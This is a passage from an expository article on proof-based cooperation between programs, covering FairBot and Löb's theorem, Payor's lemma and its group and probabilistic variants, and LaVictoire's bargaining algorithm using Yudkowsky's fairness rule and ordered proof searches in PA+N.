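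In an example from Stevens, *a*₀ is an axiom and each statement *a*ᵢ implies the next, *a*ᵢ₊₁. We can prove *a*₂ in three steps, and *a*ₖ for any ordinary *k* in the same way. In a non-standard model the chain can continue to a non-standard number *K*, and the model contains a "proof" of *a*_K, although nobody could finish writing it. If FairBot reasons within such a model, Stevens argues, the threshold for cooperation could be a number like *K*. FairBot would then need a non-standard number of steps to prove that both copies cooperate, and no real computer would get that far.

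The objection fails because the threshold *k̂* is an ordinary number. The theorem is that there is a number *k̂* such that PA proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* > *k̂*. "There is a number" comes before the claim about what PA proves, even in the formula that Stevens quotes from the fourth version of the preprint. It is therefore a statement about PA made from outside it, where "number" means an ordinary number. The final preprint, which Critch posted a month after Stevens's note, puts the threshold in the same place, as do Duclaux and colleagues when they restate the theorem from the journal article. Stevens gets his reading by restricting the entire statement, including its claim about what PA proves, to the elements of one model.

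The proof also shows that *k̂* depends on the lengths of a few particular proofs, each a finite text, and on when one ordinary function overtakes another. FairBot examines finite strings of symbols and checks whether each is a proof, rather than working inside a model.

Stevens would have a stronger case if the theorem established only that PA *proves* that a threshold exists. A consistent but unsound system can prove that some number has a property when no ordinary number has it. Even with only that weaker result, PA's soundness would still guarantee an ordinary threshold. In practice, though, *k̂* could be finite and still far too large for any computer, because the theorem doesn't give its size.

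### The checking cost in a concrete system

Critch's 2016 theorem does not specify the function *e*. The version that Critch, Dennis and Russell used in 2022 assumes that *e* is linear, which is one of several efficiency assumptions they listed about an unspecified extension of PA. Duclaux and colleagues replaced these assumptions with proofs for one specific system. The proofs are in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, statements and architecture, and AI agents wrote most of the Lean code.

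Their system is PA with two extra symbols, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, so a search with budget *k* is finite. Numbers are written in binary, which makes their names as short as the argument requires.

The hard part was proving bounded inner necessitation. Duclaux and colleagues prove it for all *k* at once, with a degree-16 polynomial as the proof-expansion function *e*. The proof took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean.

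Part of their method makes use of the non-standard models that worried Stevens. To show that the system proves a statement, they show that the statement holds in every model of the system, including the non-standard ones. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the statement then has an ordinary finite proof.

A polynomial overhead of degree 16 is much worse than a linear one, but any polynomial overhead is low enough for FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore show, without unproved assumptions about efficiency, that two copies of FairBot cooperate for all sufficiently large budgets.

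"Sufficiently large" could mean very large. If the budget *k* is one billion, lg *k* is about 30 and (lg *k*)¹⁶ is about 4 × 10²³, which is far more than *k*. With all constants set to 1, *k* doesn't overtake (lg *k*)¹⁶ until about 3 × 10³². The degree-16 polynomial is only an upper bound on the work of checking, so the real threshold may be much lower, but the bound doesn't guarantee anything for budgets that a computer could use.

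The difference is even greater for the allowance G. Duclaux and colleagues don't list the theorem on G-fair programs among their main mechanised results. But if we put a polynomial checking cost of degree 16 into Critch's condition, *f*(*k*) = (lg *k*)¹⁷ grows fast enough, and G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ¹⁷. For a counterpart with 10,000 symbols of code, the allowance is then 6 × 10⁶⁸ symbols instead of 600 million. The logical result still holds when the cost is polynomial, but the figure of 600 million symbols assumes a linear cost.

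### Running the counterpart instead

Given these numbers, it may seem better for a program to run its counterpart's code and see what it does. Duclaux and colleagues name two examples of this approach, Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) and *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* (2025), by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer. Two such programs could run each other forever, which Levine's fix prevents by adding a small probability ε of acting without a simulation.

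Suppose each program accepts outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs its counterpart and copies the result. When two such programs run against each other, each simulation starts another until one of them accepts outright. All the earlier ones then copy that acceptance, so both programs accept with certainty. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 99 nested simulations on average, which takes far less computation than searching through all strings up to some length.

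The program is slightly less safe than FairBot because it accepts with probability ε even against a counterpart that always declines, whereas FairBot never does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier and ε = 1%, it earns 0.99 points on average against DefectBot instead of 1. DefectBot's designer earns 1.02, still well below the 2 points from mutual cooperation, and so has no incentive to submit DefectBot.

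One reply in favor of proofs is Critch, Dennis and Russell's point that a proof can skip most of a program's run. FairBot shows how much work this can save. Running a FairBot with budget *k* may require checking a number of strings exponential in the length of the proof it seeks, while the proof that it accepts its copy has only a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of lg *k*. A simulator that meets a FairBot has to run the entire search, unless the simulator happens to accept outright, whereas someone who already has the short proof can skip the search.

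But this reply compares simulation with a proof that somebody has already found. Critch found the general argument by thinking about the programs, which a blind search can't do. For two programs that have to produce their own evidence, simulation takes far less computation, provided that the counterpart runs quickly. Proofs are better when the counterpart is slow to run, or when even a small chance of accepting alone is too great a risk.

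Duclaux and colleagues regard the two methods as closely related, because a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* addresses whether the methods can also work together. They can when an unbounded FairBot meets a simulator of the kind described above. If PA proves that the simulator is certain to accept, FairBot accepts. If FairBot accepts, the simulator is certain to accept too, since it either accepts outright or copies FairBot. PA can prove both of these implications, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the simulator is certain to accept, and the two programs reach agreement.

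## Accepting on a conditional promise, with or without Löb's theorem

A FairBot accepts only after it proves outright that its counterpart accepts. People often accept on a weaker condition, such as "I'll sign if my signing means that you'll sign too". Critch and colleagues turned this condition into a program called CIMCIC, for "Cooperate if My Cooperation Implies Cooperation". It accepts if it can prove "if I accept, the other program accepts" within its search limit, and otherwise declines.

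Two CIMCICs seem bound to end in a stand-off, since nothing in their code tells either of them to move first. With *a* and *b* again standing for "A accepts" and "B accepts", and with unlimited searches, their code gives:

- *a* ↔ □(*a* → *b*)
- *b* ↔ □(*b* → *a*)

A proof that both programs accept would satisfy both conditions, because a conditional follows from its conclusion. So PA proves □(*a* ∧ *b*) → (*a* ∧ *b*), and by Löb's theorem it proves that both accept. Critch and colleagues prove the same result for limited proof searches with a large enough budget, and for a CIMCIC facing a FairBot.

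CIMCIC is unexploitable. If it accepts, it has proved that its acceptance implies the other program's acceptance. A sound system proves only true implications, so the other program does accept.

With unlimited searches, CIMCIC accepts no more counterparts than FairBot does, even though *a* → *b* is a weaker statement than *b*. Suppose PA proves *a* → *b*. Then A's search succeeds, PA can verify that it succeeds, and so PA proves *a*. PA therefore also proves *b*, which is what a FairBot looks for. The weaker condition can only shorten the proof. For example, when a CIMCIC meets an exact copy of itself, *a* and *b* are the same sentence, so the condition is "if *a* then *a*" and its proof takes one line, whereas a FairBot facing its copy needs the whole Löbian argument.

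### A conditional that makes itself true

The 2022 paper also contains a program meant to pre-empt exploitation. DIMCID ("Defect if My Cooperation Implies Defection") defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies the other program's defection, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues posed its game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. CooperateBot never defects, so it seems DIMCID could never prove that its own cooperation would lead CooperateBot to defect.

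Duclaux and colleagues report that Löb's theorem refutes this answer. The reason takes only a few lines. Let *d* be "DIMCID defects" and let *q* be "the other program defects". PA proves:

1. *d* → (¬*d* → *q*), because a conditional with a false premise is true.
2. □*d* → □(¬*d* → *q*), by D1 and D2.
3. □(¬*d* → *q*) → *d*, from DIMCID's code.
4. □*d* → *d*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. *d*, by Löb's theorem.

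The argument uses no information about *q*, so DIMCID defects against every counterpart. With a limited search, it defects against any given counterpart once its budget is large enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it scores 3 against CooperateBot, which scores 0. Critch and colleagues proved that DIMCID reaches mutual defection against itself and against CUPOD, and those results still hold. The argument also settles the game against FairBot, which they left open. Both programs defect, because DIMCID always defects and FairBot is unexploitable.

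The mistake is to read "if I cooperate, the other program defects" as a prediction about what cooperation would cause. In classical logic the sentence is also true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate. So a proof that DIMCID defects also yields a proof of the condition on which it defects, and DIMCID then defects, which makes the first proof's conclusion true.

CIMCIC's condition, *a* → *b*, is also true if CIMCIC declines. But if PA proved that CIMCIC declines, CIMCIC would find a proof of *a* → *b* and accept, so PA can't prove that CIMCIC declines if PA is sound. CIMCIC makes its premise true by acting on the proof it finds, whereas DIMCID makes its premise false.

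### Payor's change to the condition

James Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) looks for conditions that lead to agreement more directly. It begins with what is in effect a CIMCIC, A, facing a FairBot, B. Since A accepts only when it finds a proof, PA proves *a* → □*a* using D3. B's code gives □*a* → *b*. Together these give *a* → *b*, so A accepts, and then B does too. This proof needs no self-referential sentence, but Payor was still dissatisfied because it works only if B can establish that A never accepts without a proof.

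He therefore changed the condition to □*a* → *b*, "if my acceptance is provable, the other program accepts". Against a FairBot, this condition is a line of the FairBot's code, so A proves it immediately and accepts. By D1, A's acceptance is then provable, so the FairBot accepts too.

Two programs of Payor's kind also accept each other. Their code gives *a* ↔ □(□*a* → *b*) and *b* ↔ □(□*b* → *a*), and the proof system S proves:

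1. *b* → (□*a* → *b*), a tautology.
2. □*b* → □(□*a* → *b*), by D1 and D2.
3. □*b* → *a*, from line 2 and A's code.
4. □(□*b* → *a*), by D1 applied to line 3.
5. *b*, from line 4 and B's code.
6. □*b*, by D1 applied to line 5.
7. *a*, from lines 3 and 6.

These programs are unexploitable too. If A accepts, its successful search is a finite calculation that S can reproduce, so □*a* is true. A has also found a proof of □*a* → *b*. If S is sound, that conditional is true, so B accepts.

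The extra □ would also fix DIMCID, at least with unlimited searches. Suppose DIMCID defected only if it found a proof of "if my cooperation is provable, the other program defects". Against CooperateBot, such a proof would show that DIMCID's cooperation is unprovable, and no consistent system of this kind can prove that a sentence is unprovable in that same system. The modified program would therefore cooperate with CooperateBot and still defect against DefectBot.

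### Payor's lemma

The general result behind these programs is Payor's lemma: if S proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then S proves *x*. The proof has six lines.

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), a tautology.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), by D1 and D2.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), by D1 applied to line 4.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads *x* as "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy, in a narrow sense, if verifying that it will cooperate is enough to make it cooperate (□*x* → *x*). The assumption in line 3 is that the group cooperates if it can verify that it is trustworthy. From this alone, it follows that the group is trustworthy, can verify that it is, and therefore cooperates.

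Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one uses neither a self-referential sentence nor D3, the step from □*x* to □□*x*, but the lemma's assumption is stronger. Line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, so in PA the lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem couldn't. It does give designers who are free to choose their programs' conditions a simpler proof, which still works for a notion of □ that lacks D3.

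### Groups

Andrew Critch applied the lemma to groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Each member may search for proofs in its own system, which must extend PA. Let *u* be "every member accepts", and let □ᵤ*p* mean that every member's system proves *p* (the subscript isn't a length here). A member accepts if its own system proves □ᵤ*u* → *u*, meaning that if every member's system proves that all members accept, then they all do.

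If every system proves this conditional, every member accepts. That gives □ᵤ(□ᵤ*u* → *u*) → *u*, the assumption of Payor's lemma with □ᵤ in place of □. D1 and D2 hold for □ᵤ because they hold for each member's system, so the lemma applies and PA proves *u*. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this proof, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

Some readers of the post noticed that a member would also accept if it could prove that no argument for unanimity exists, because the conditional would then have a false premise. One called this property self-destructive. The reply was that, by Löb's theorem, a program can never prove that no such argument exists.

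That reply is correct when all members search in the same system, but it fails when their systems differ. Suppose A searches in PA+1, B's system is listed as PA, and B's code always declines. PA proves that B declines, so PA+1 proves that PA contains no proof of *u*. A can therefore prove that □ᵤ*u* is false. This makes □ᵤ*u* → *u* provable, so A accepts alone. The proof of agreement doesn't use Löb's theorem, but the argument that this test is safe does. In a single sound system, a member that proves □*u* → *u* can safely accept because, by Löb's theorem, the system also proves *u*.

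Payor's own group construction avoids this danger. Each member accepts if it proves "if *my* acceptance is provable, all the others accept". When a member accepts, the premise is true, so if the proof system is sound, the others accept too. With three members, the proof starts by assuming that C's acceptance is provable. A and B are then in the position of the two programs above, so they both accept. This proves C's conditional, so C accepts and the assumption holds. The proof extends to larger groups by removing one member at a time. It needs D3 because A and B must use □*c* inside their own proofs, where it appears as □□*c*.

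### The loop cutter

Payor also separated out the part of a program that breaks the circle and called it a loop cutter. Let X be a loop cutter, and let *x* mean "X activates". X activates exactly when it proves that B will accept if X's activation is provable, so *x* ↔ □(□*x* → *b*). Program A accepts if it proves *x*, and B is a FairBot, which accepts if it proves *a*.

Suppose *x* is provable. Then by D3 it is provably provable, so A's acceptance is provable too, and B accepts. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □*x* → *b*. X was searching for this proof, so it activates, and both programs accept.

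A group can share one loop cutter, X, that tests □*x* → *u*. Each member accepts if it proves that X activates, so the members' code directly gives □*x* → *u*, and only D1 is needed to finish the argument. But the members must also agree beforehand on which X to refer to. Payor warned that a central mechanism is open to manipulation if its checks are unreliable, and he didn't clearly prefer it to having every member do its own checking.

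While writing the post, Payor realised that a loop cutter can prove Löb's theorem. Assume that S proves □*p* → *p*, and let *x* ↔ □(*x* → *p*). If X activates, its activation is provable, by D3. Since *x* → *p* is also provable, *p* is provable, and therefore true by the assumption. S has now proved *x* → *p*, so X activates, and *p* follows. The diagonal lemma supplies X, as it supplied L in the usual proof. Payor concluded that his constructions might be closer to Löb's theorem than he had hoped. He later added that they did seem better founded, though he had no good explanation for why.

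The proofs of agreement in this section draw on the following facts about □:

| Programs | Each accepts if it proves | Facts used |
|---|---|---|
| Two differently written CIMCICs | if I accept, the other accepts | Löb's theorem (D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma) |
| Two of Payor's programs | if my acceptance is provable, the other accepts | D1, D2 |
| Three or more of Payor's programs | if my acceptance is provable, all the others accept | D1, D2, D3 |
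| Critch's group | if unanimity is provable to everyone, it happens | D1, D2 |
| Group with a shared loop cutter | the loop cutter activates | D1 |

PA and its usual extensions have all of these properties, so designers using one of them can choose any row, as long as □ refers to the same system throughout. Critch's test relaxes that requirement, but each member then needs a list of the other members and their proof systems.

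None of these proofs includes a symbol count, either. In the comments on his post, Critch conjectured a version of the lemma for short, medium and long proofs, but he hadn't yet worked out the lengths.

### Belief instead of proof

The shorter list of facts matters more if □*p* means that a program assigns *p* a probability above some threshold *c*, rather than that it has a proof of *p*. Abram Demski examined this reading in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023). D2 fails under it, because if *a* → *b* and *a* each have a probability above *c*, it follows only that *b* has a probability above 2*c* − 1. With a threshold of 0.9, *b* is guaranteed only a probability above 0.8, and further steps can lower that bound again.

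Payor's proof uses D2 only in line 2, where the implication inside the □ is the tautology from line 1. If *a* provably implies *b*, then *b* is at least as probable as *a*, so belief in *a* carries over to *b*. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also applies D2 to an implication that is only assumed to be provable, and this argument doesn't avoid the weakening there.

Demski's argument still needs a consistent logic in which programs can assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. Yudhister Kumar proposed one in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), building on a 2012 construction by Paul Christiano. In Kumar's version, members of a group may have different thresholds, and they cooperate when the evidence for unanimity passes every threshold. But his proof treats having probability 1 as equivalent to being provable. A commenter objected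 that, in Christiano's logic, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" gets probability 1 although it is neither provable nor true. Kumar later wrote that the post's framing was somewhat confused and shouldn't be taken literally, though he stood by some of its intuitions. The probabilities are also uncomputable, so no program could use them as they stand.

Another comment on Kumar's post considers members that don't always accept when their condition is met. If three members each accept with a probability above 0.9, unanimity has a probability above 0.7, since each member can reduce it by at most 0.1. If each accepts with a probability of two thirds, the lower bound on unanimity is zero. Above that level, the conclusion is only that the members assign some probability to unanimity, so whether they cooperate depends on how accurate their estimates are.

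The probabilistic lemma thus remains a proposal, and the wiki page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes it as a possibility. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) explains that the lemma would be useful, since agreements based on Löb's theorem can fail merely because one program reasons in PA and another in PA+1, even if both consider the two systems almost certainly sound. It also points out that Critch's strategy assumes a known game with a fixed meaning of "cooperate", and it leaves open how to turn the lemma into a general procedure for making decisions. Programs that are still bargaining over (2, 3) and (3, 2) have no fixed meaning of "cooperate" to substitute for *x*.

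## Splitting a surplus by testing deals in a fixed order

If FairBot A accepts only (3, 2) and FairBot B accepts only (2, 3), both get 0. Patrick LaVictoire, who co-wrote the 2014 robust cooperation paper with Barasz, designed a bargaining program that avoids this.

Making A more flexible lets other designers exploit it. Suppose A tries (3, 2) first and, if that fails, tries (2, 3). A designer who expects to meet A can submit a stubborn program that does its part only in (2, 3). A's first search then fails, its second succeeds, and the stubborn program gets 3. The same thing happens with a longer list of efficient deals, because a stubborn program can hold out for whichever deal gives it the most. Designers therefore gain by submitting stubborn programs, and two stubborn programs that hold out for different deals get 0 again.

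LaVictoire's program starts with a fairness point, the division it treats as fair. This could be the Nash bargaining solution, but the method also works with other divisions. The program also needs a rule for dealing with counterparts that have a different fairness point, and LaVictoire took this rule from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Accepting an unfair deal only if the other side loses too

Yudkowsky explains the rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, using a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives (3, 3) and mutual defection gives (2, 2). If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Four rounds of mutual cooperation therefore give (12, 12), and four rounds of mutual defection give (8, 8).

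Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair, but the other player will cooperate in only three rounds and wants you to cooperate in all four. That deal yields (9, 14), which is better for you than (8, 8). Yudkowsky would still refuse it, because if you were known to accept such deals, nobody would offer you anything better.

Now suppose the other player sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. If you accept (11, 13), you reward players for holding beliefs that favour them. But you can safely accept (10, 11). The other player then gets 11, less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with you, so it gains nothing from its view of fairness. The other player can accept (10, 11) for the same reason, since you get 10, less than the 11 it considers fair for you. Both of you do better than (8, 8).

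LaVictoire turned this into a simple test in which a program accepts any feasible deal that gives the other program no more than it would get at the first program's fairness point. In the earlier bargaining problem, suppose A's fairness point is (3, 2) and B's is (2, 3). A accepts any deal that gives B at most 2, and B accepts any deal that gives A at most 2. The best deal that passes both tests is (2, 2).

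Each program gets the payoff assigned to it in the other's fairness point, so it can't raise its own payoff by claiming more. The table compares this with a compromise halfway between the two fairness points. B's fairness point stays at (2, 3) throughout, and only A's changes.

| A's fairness point | Halfway compromise | Yudkowsky's rule |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| (2.5, 2.5) | (2.25, 2.75) | (2, 2.5) |
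| (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |

With the halfway compromise, A's payoff rises from 2 to 2.5 as its claim becomes more extreme. Under Yudkowsky's rule, A gets 2 in every row. Its claim affects only B's payoff, which falls from 3 to 2.

The two programs that end at (2, 2) also form a program equilibrium. B never does its part in a deal that gives A more than 2, so A's designer can't earn more by submitting a different program, and the same goes for B's designer. But the rule doesn't determine which fairness points the designers should start with. Yudkowsky calls the fair solution "magical" for this reason, and asks only what a program should do once it has one.

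### What the slope is for

In the version above, A's limit on B's payoff is 2 however little A receives. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed this flat version. Yudkowsky's own rule lowers the limit on the other player's payoff as the program's own payoff falls. He describes a list of acceptable deals that begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the program's own payoff first, so the program loses 2 and the other player loses 1 at each step. The list should stop well before the no-agreement point, which remains the last resort.

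The flat rule removes the reward for extreme claims but doesn't penalize them. In the table, B's payoff depends entirely on A's fairness point, and A can lower that payoff without losing anything. Another commenter imagined players he called pirates, who choose whatever is worst for the other player when their own payoff is the same either way. Under the flat rule, a pirate can claim as much as possible without reducing its own payoff. A player could also threaten to do this unless the other made concessions, and it would lose nothing by carrying out the threat.

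Even a slight slope changes this. Suppose each program lowers the other's limit by 0.1 for every point by which its own payoff falls short of its fairness point. With fairness points (3, 2) and (2, 3), the best deal that both accept satisfies these equations, in which *x* is A's payoff and *y* is B's:

- *y* = 2 − 0.1(3 − *x*)
- *x* = 2 − 0.1(3 − *y*)

Both payoffs are then about 1.89. A would have received about 1.94 if it had treated (2.5, 2.5) as fair, and 2 if it had agreed with B on (2, 3). Claiming more now slightly lowers A's payoff, so each designer has a reason to move towards the other's view of what is fair.

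Yudkowsky's main argument for the slope concerns a population of programs that includes a few pushovers. Suppose most counterparts treat (2.5, 2.5) as fair, but some will accept (3, 2). Under the flat rule, A should claim (3, 2) even if only one pushover exists, because A still gets 2.5 from every other program. If every designer reasons this way, two programs that each claim 3 will meet and get (2, 2) instead of (2.5, 2.5).

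With a slope of 0.1, A gets about 2.44 instead of 2.5 when it claims (3, 2) against an ordinary counterpart, a loss of 1/18 of a point. Against a pushover, it gains at most half a point, or 9/18. A therefore loses on average by making the claim if fewer than one counterpart in ten is a pushover. A steeper slope would deter exaggeration in populations with more pushovers, but would also waste more when two programs sincerely disagree.

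Some commenters thought that programs able to read each other's code could manage with almost no slope. One argued that a penalty of zero is best if a program's code shows that it never gives in to threats, because any penalty only increases the loss from honest disagreement. That argument addresses threats but not pushovers. LaVictoire describes the sloped version as better but uses the flat one for simplicity.

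Under either version, a program has to count everything the counterpart can gain, including from others. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer thinks your price for paperclips is too high. You might offer half as many at a lower price, expecting the buyer to end up worse off than if they had accepted your fair price. But if the shop next door makes the same offer, the buyer can get the full number at the lower price, and so gains by refusing the fair one.

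### The grid and the order

The rule identifies a deal, but the programs still have to agree on it by proof. A program can test only finitely many deals, so LaVictoire starts with a grid. He assumes that each player has finitely many actions and that the game has a single Nash equilibrium, which he uses as the default and places at (0, 0). He then draws a grid line through each player's payoff in every efficient outcome that the players can reach without a lottery. The candidate deals are the feasible points where the lines cross.

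In the example, the efficient outcomes without a lottery are (2, 3) and (3, 2), so the lines are at 2 and 3 for both A's payoff and B's. They cross at four points, but (3, 3) isn't feasible because the payoffs can't add up to more than 5. That leaves (2, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 2).

The programs can reach (2, 2) with a lottery that selects (2, 3) 40% of the time, (3, 2) 40% of the time, and no agreement 20% of the time. Each program then gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2 on average. They need a shared source of random numbers so that both follow the same draw.

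Next, the programs need an order in which to test the deals. Benja Fallenstein, another co-author of the 2014 paper, suggested giving both programs the same numbered list. LaVictoire orders the list by level, which is the number of grid lines crossed on the way from (0, 0) to the deal, counting both directions and including the lines on which the deal lies. The deal (2, 2) has level 2, one line in each direction. Both (2, 3) and (3, 2) have level 3. The list starts with the highest level, and the order within a level doesn't matter here, so let it be:

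1. (2, 3)
2. (3, 2)
3. (2, 2)

Counting lines has an advantage over adding up payoffs because it doesn't depend on the arbitrary units in which we measure each player's payoff. If we multiplied all of B's payoffs by 10, the sums would change, but each deal would still lie on the same grid lines and have the same level.

Higher levels have to come first because otherwise the programs might agree on a worse deal before testing a better one. Suppose both programs regard (2, 3) as fair. Both then accept (2, 3) and also (2, 2). If (2, 2) were first on the list, they would agree on it, and B would get one point less with no gain to A.

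When the programs disagree and each favours itself, ordering the deals by level leads them to the right one. Suppose the best deal both accept gives A a payoff of *x* and B a payoff of *y*. If *x* and *y* are the limits the programs set for each other, every other deal both accept gives A at most *x* and B at most *y*, and gives at least one of them less. That deal is therefore fewer grid steps from (0, 0) and comes later in the list.

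### The algorithm at work

Each program goes through the numbered list and skips the deals it finds unacceptable. When it reaches an acceptable deal with number N, it searches for a proof in PA+N that the other program does its part in that deal. If it finds one, it does its own part and stops. If it reaches the end of the list, it plays its default.

The two sides of a deal can involve different actions, so each program also needs information about which side it is on. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds this requirement when extending the earlier proof-based programs to games with more players and actions.

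With A's fairness point at (3, 2) and B's at (2, 3), A accepts (3, 2) and (2, 2), while B accepts (2, 3) and (2, 2). The search goes as follows:

| Deal | Program A | Program B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. (2, 3) | skips it, since B would get 3 | searches in PA+1 | B finds no proof |
| 2. (3, 2) | searches in PA+2 | skips it, since A would get 3 | A finds no proof |
| 3. (2, 2) | searches in PA+3 | searches in PA+3 | both find a proof |

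B's search for the first deal fails because A's code prevents A from doing its part in (2, 3), and A's search for the second deal fails for the same reason.

To agree on the third deal, each program must prove that the other reaches it. They can do this in PA+3. Its axioms include the consistency of PA+1 and PA+2, so it proves that B's search in PA+1 and A's search in PA+2 both fail. Let *a* mean "A does its part in (2, 2)", let *b* mean "B does its part in (2, 2)", and let □ stand for provability in PA+3. Given the failed searches, PA+3 proves *a* ↔ □*b* and *b* ↔ □*a*. These are the equivalences for two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again shows that *a* and *b* are both provable. Both programs find their proofs and carry out the deal.

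Like FairBot, both programs are unexploitable as long as the system they search in is sound.

### Why the proof system must get stronger

If the programs used plain PA for every search, they would not agree on (2, 2), even though they would test the same deals in the same order and their earlier searches would still fail.

B does its part in (2, 2) only if its search for a proof about (2, 3) has failed. PA can't prove that a search through its own proofs fails, so A finds no proof that B will do its part. B finds no such proof about A for the same reason. Both programs get 0, although both would have accepted (2, 2).

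Using a stronger system for each successive deal removes this obstacle, because PA+N can prove that the searches in all the weaker systems failed. The numbering includes skipped deals so that both programs test a given deal in the same system. If A tested (2, 2) in PA+1 instead, it would have to prove in PA+1 that B's search in PA+1 fails, which is impossible if PA+1 is consistent.

The programs thus use a failed search as a signal to move to another offer, whereas a FairBot only falls back on its default. The counterpart has to be able to prove that this offer comes next.

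### What the disagreement costs

The payoffs at (2, 2) total 4, but the programs could have reached 5. A fair coin toss between their favourite deals would have given each program 2.5. The lottery for (2, 2) differs from that coin toss only in its 20% chance of no agreement, so the programs in effect lose the whole surplus one time in five.

Each program even refuses a deal that would help the other at no loss to itself. A gets 2 at both (2, 2) and (2, 3), while B would get 3 at (2, 3). But if A accepted (2, 3) because it loses nothing, B's claim would have gained B an extra point, and designers would have a reason to make such claims. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) calls (2, 2) the Pareto meet minimum, the best point from which each player could move to its own favourite deal without lowering the other's payoff.

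The grid can cause a further loss even when both programs use the same standard of fairness. Suppose both treat the Nash solution (2.5, 2.5) as fair. A accepts deals that give B at most 2.5, which on this grid are (3, 2) and (2, 2). B accepts (2, 3) and (2, 2). They end up at (2, 2) again because (2.5, 2.5) isn't on the list.

Adding grid lines at 2.5 solves this. The list then has six deals, and (2.5, 2.5) is among the three with the highest level, so the programs agree on it. But both programs must use the added lines, or the same deal will have different numbers in their lists. So the designers must agree on how fine the grid is as well as on the order.

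### More than two programs

The rule extends to larger groups. Each program accepts a deal if no other member gets more than that member would get at the program's own fairness point. If these limits are jointly feasible, each member gets the smallest payoff it would get at any other member's fairness point.

For example, suppose three programs can divide 6 points in any way. A considers (3, 1.5, 1.5) fair, B considers (1.5, 3, 1.5) fair, and C considers (2, 2, 2) fair. B limits A to 1.5, A limits B to 1.5, and both limit C to 1.5. The group settles on (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and wastes a quarter of the surplus. C gets less than the equal share it considers fair, because its payoff depends on the least generous of the others. The search works as before, with levels that count the grid lines in all three directions.

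*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises Yudkowsky's rule for any number of players. Each player has a fair set, the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The group chooses an outcome that is in everyone's fair set and isn't Pareto-dominated by any other such outcome. The post proves that one always exists under roughly these conditions: whatever the others do, each player has some response that keeps it from being exploited, and its suitable responses don't jump abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly.

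In one of the post's examples, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma could each get 1 by always cooperating, but each believes that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each applies a slope of 0.1, and they end up with about 0.77 each. The choice isn't always unique. In another example, one player always cooperates and considers any such outcome fair, while the other objects only to getting less than its counterpart. The second player may then cooperate with any probability, and none of the resulting outcomes dominates another. *Cooperative Oracles* allows an arbitrary choice among them, but separate programs would have to make the same choice.

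### Programs that are too generous

LaVictoire's algorithm has the same difficulty when both programs are generous. Suppose A regards (2, 3) as fair and B regards (3, 2) as fair, so each favours the other. Each then allows the other up to 3 points, so both accept all three deals on the list. They agree on whichever comes first, so the order within a level, which made no difference before, now decides who gets the extra point. With the list above, they agree on (2, 3), but they would have agreed on (3, 2) if the designers had swapped the first two deals.

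Each designer therefore wants the list to begin with their own favourite deal. Suppose they don't agree on a list, and A tests (3, 2) in PA+1 and (2, 3) in PA+2, while B tests them the other way round. B would do its part in (3, 2) only after its search in PA+1 failed, and PA+1 can't prove that this search fails. So A's first search finds nothing, and by the same reasoning B's first search finds nothing either.

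At the second step, A looks for a proof that B does its part in (2, 3). B would do that only if its first search had succeeded, so A finds no proof, and B's second search fails for the same reason. Both programs then try (2, 2), the third deal on both lists. PA+3 proves that the earlier searches failed, so the programs agree on this deal. They lose a fifth of the surplus because they listed the two efficient deals in different orders, even though each would have accepted either one.

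## Attempts to do without a shared order of deals

LaVictoire's algorithm works only if both programs have the same numbered list of deals, so their designers must still agree on the list in advance. Commenters on his post looked for ways to drop the list or to let the programs agree on one by proof.

An older scheme let each program choose its own order. In the discussion of Slepnev's 2010 puzzle, Vladimir Nesov proposed that a program rank every pair of actions by its own payoff, highest first, and go down the ranking until it found a proof that both players act as the pair describes. Nesov expected this to do well against arbitrary opponents. Another commenter asked how a proof for a later pair could show that the earlier searches fail, as it would have to, and Nesov added a note that the scheme was "not obviously possible". Later comments suggested letting the second search assume that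 the first has failed, much as LaVictoire's algorithm does with PA+1. But two programs with opposed preferences would still go through the pairs in opposite orders.

### Two protocols in opposite orders

Suppose two programs must each choose between two protocols, P and Q. Both protocols have the same payoff for each program, but the programs gain nothing unless they adopt the same one. LaVictoire posed a similar puzzle about three programs, any two of which fail to cooperate because PA can't prove that a search in PA fails. He didn't work out the case of two protocols, but the result follows from the same fact.

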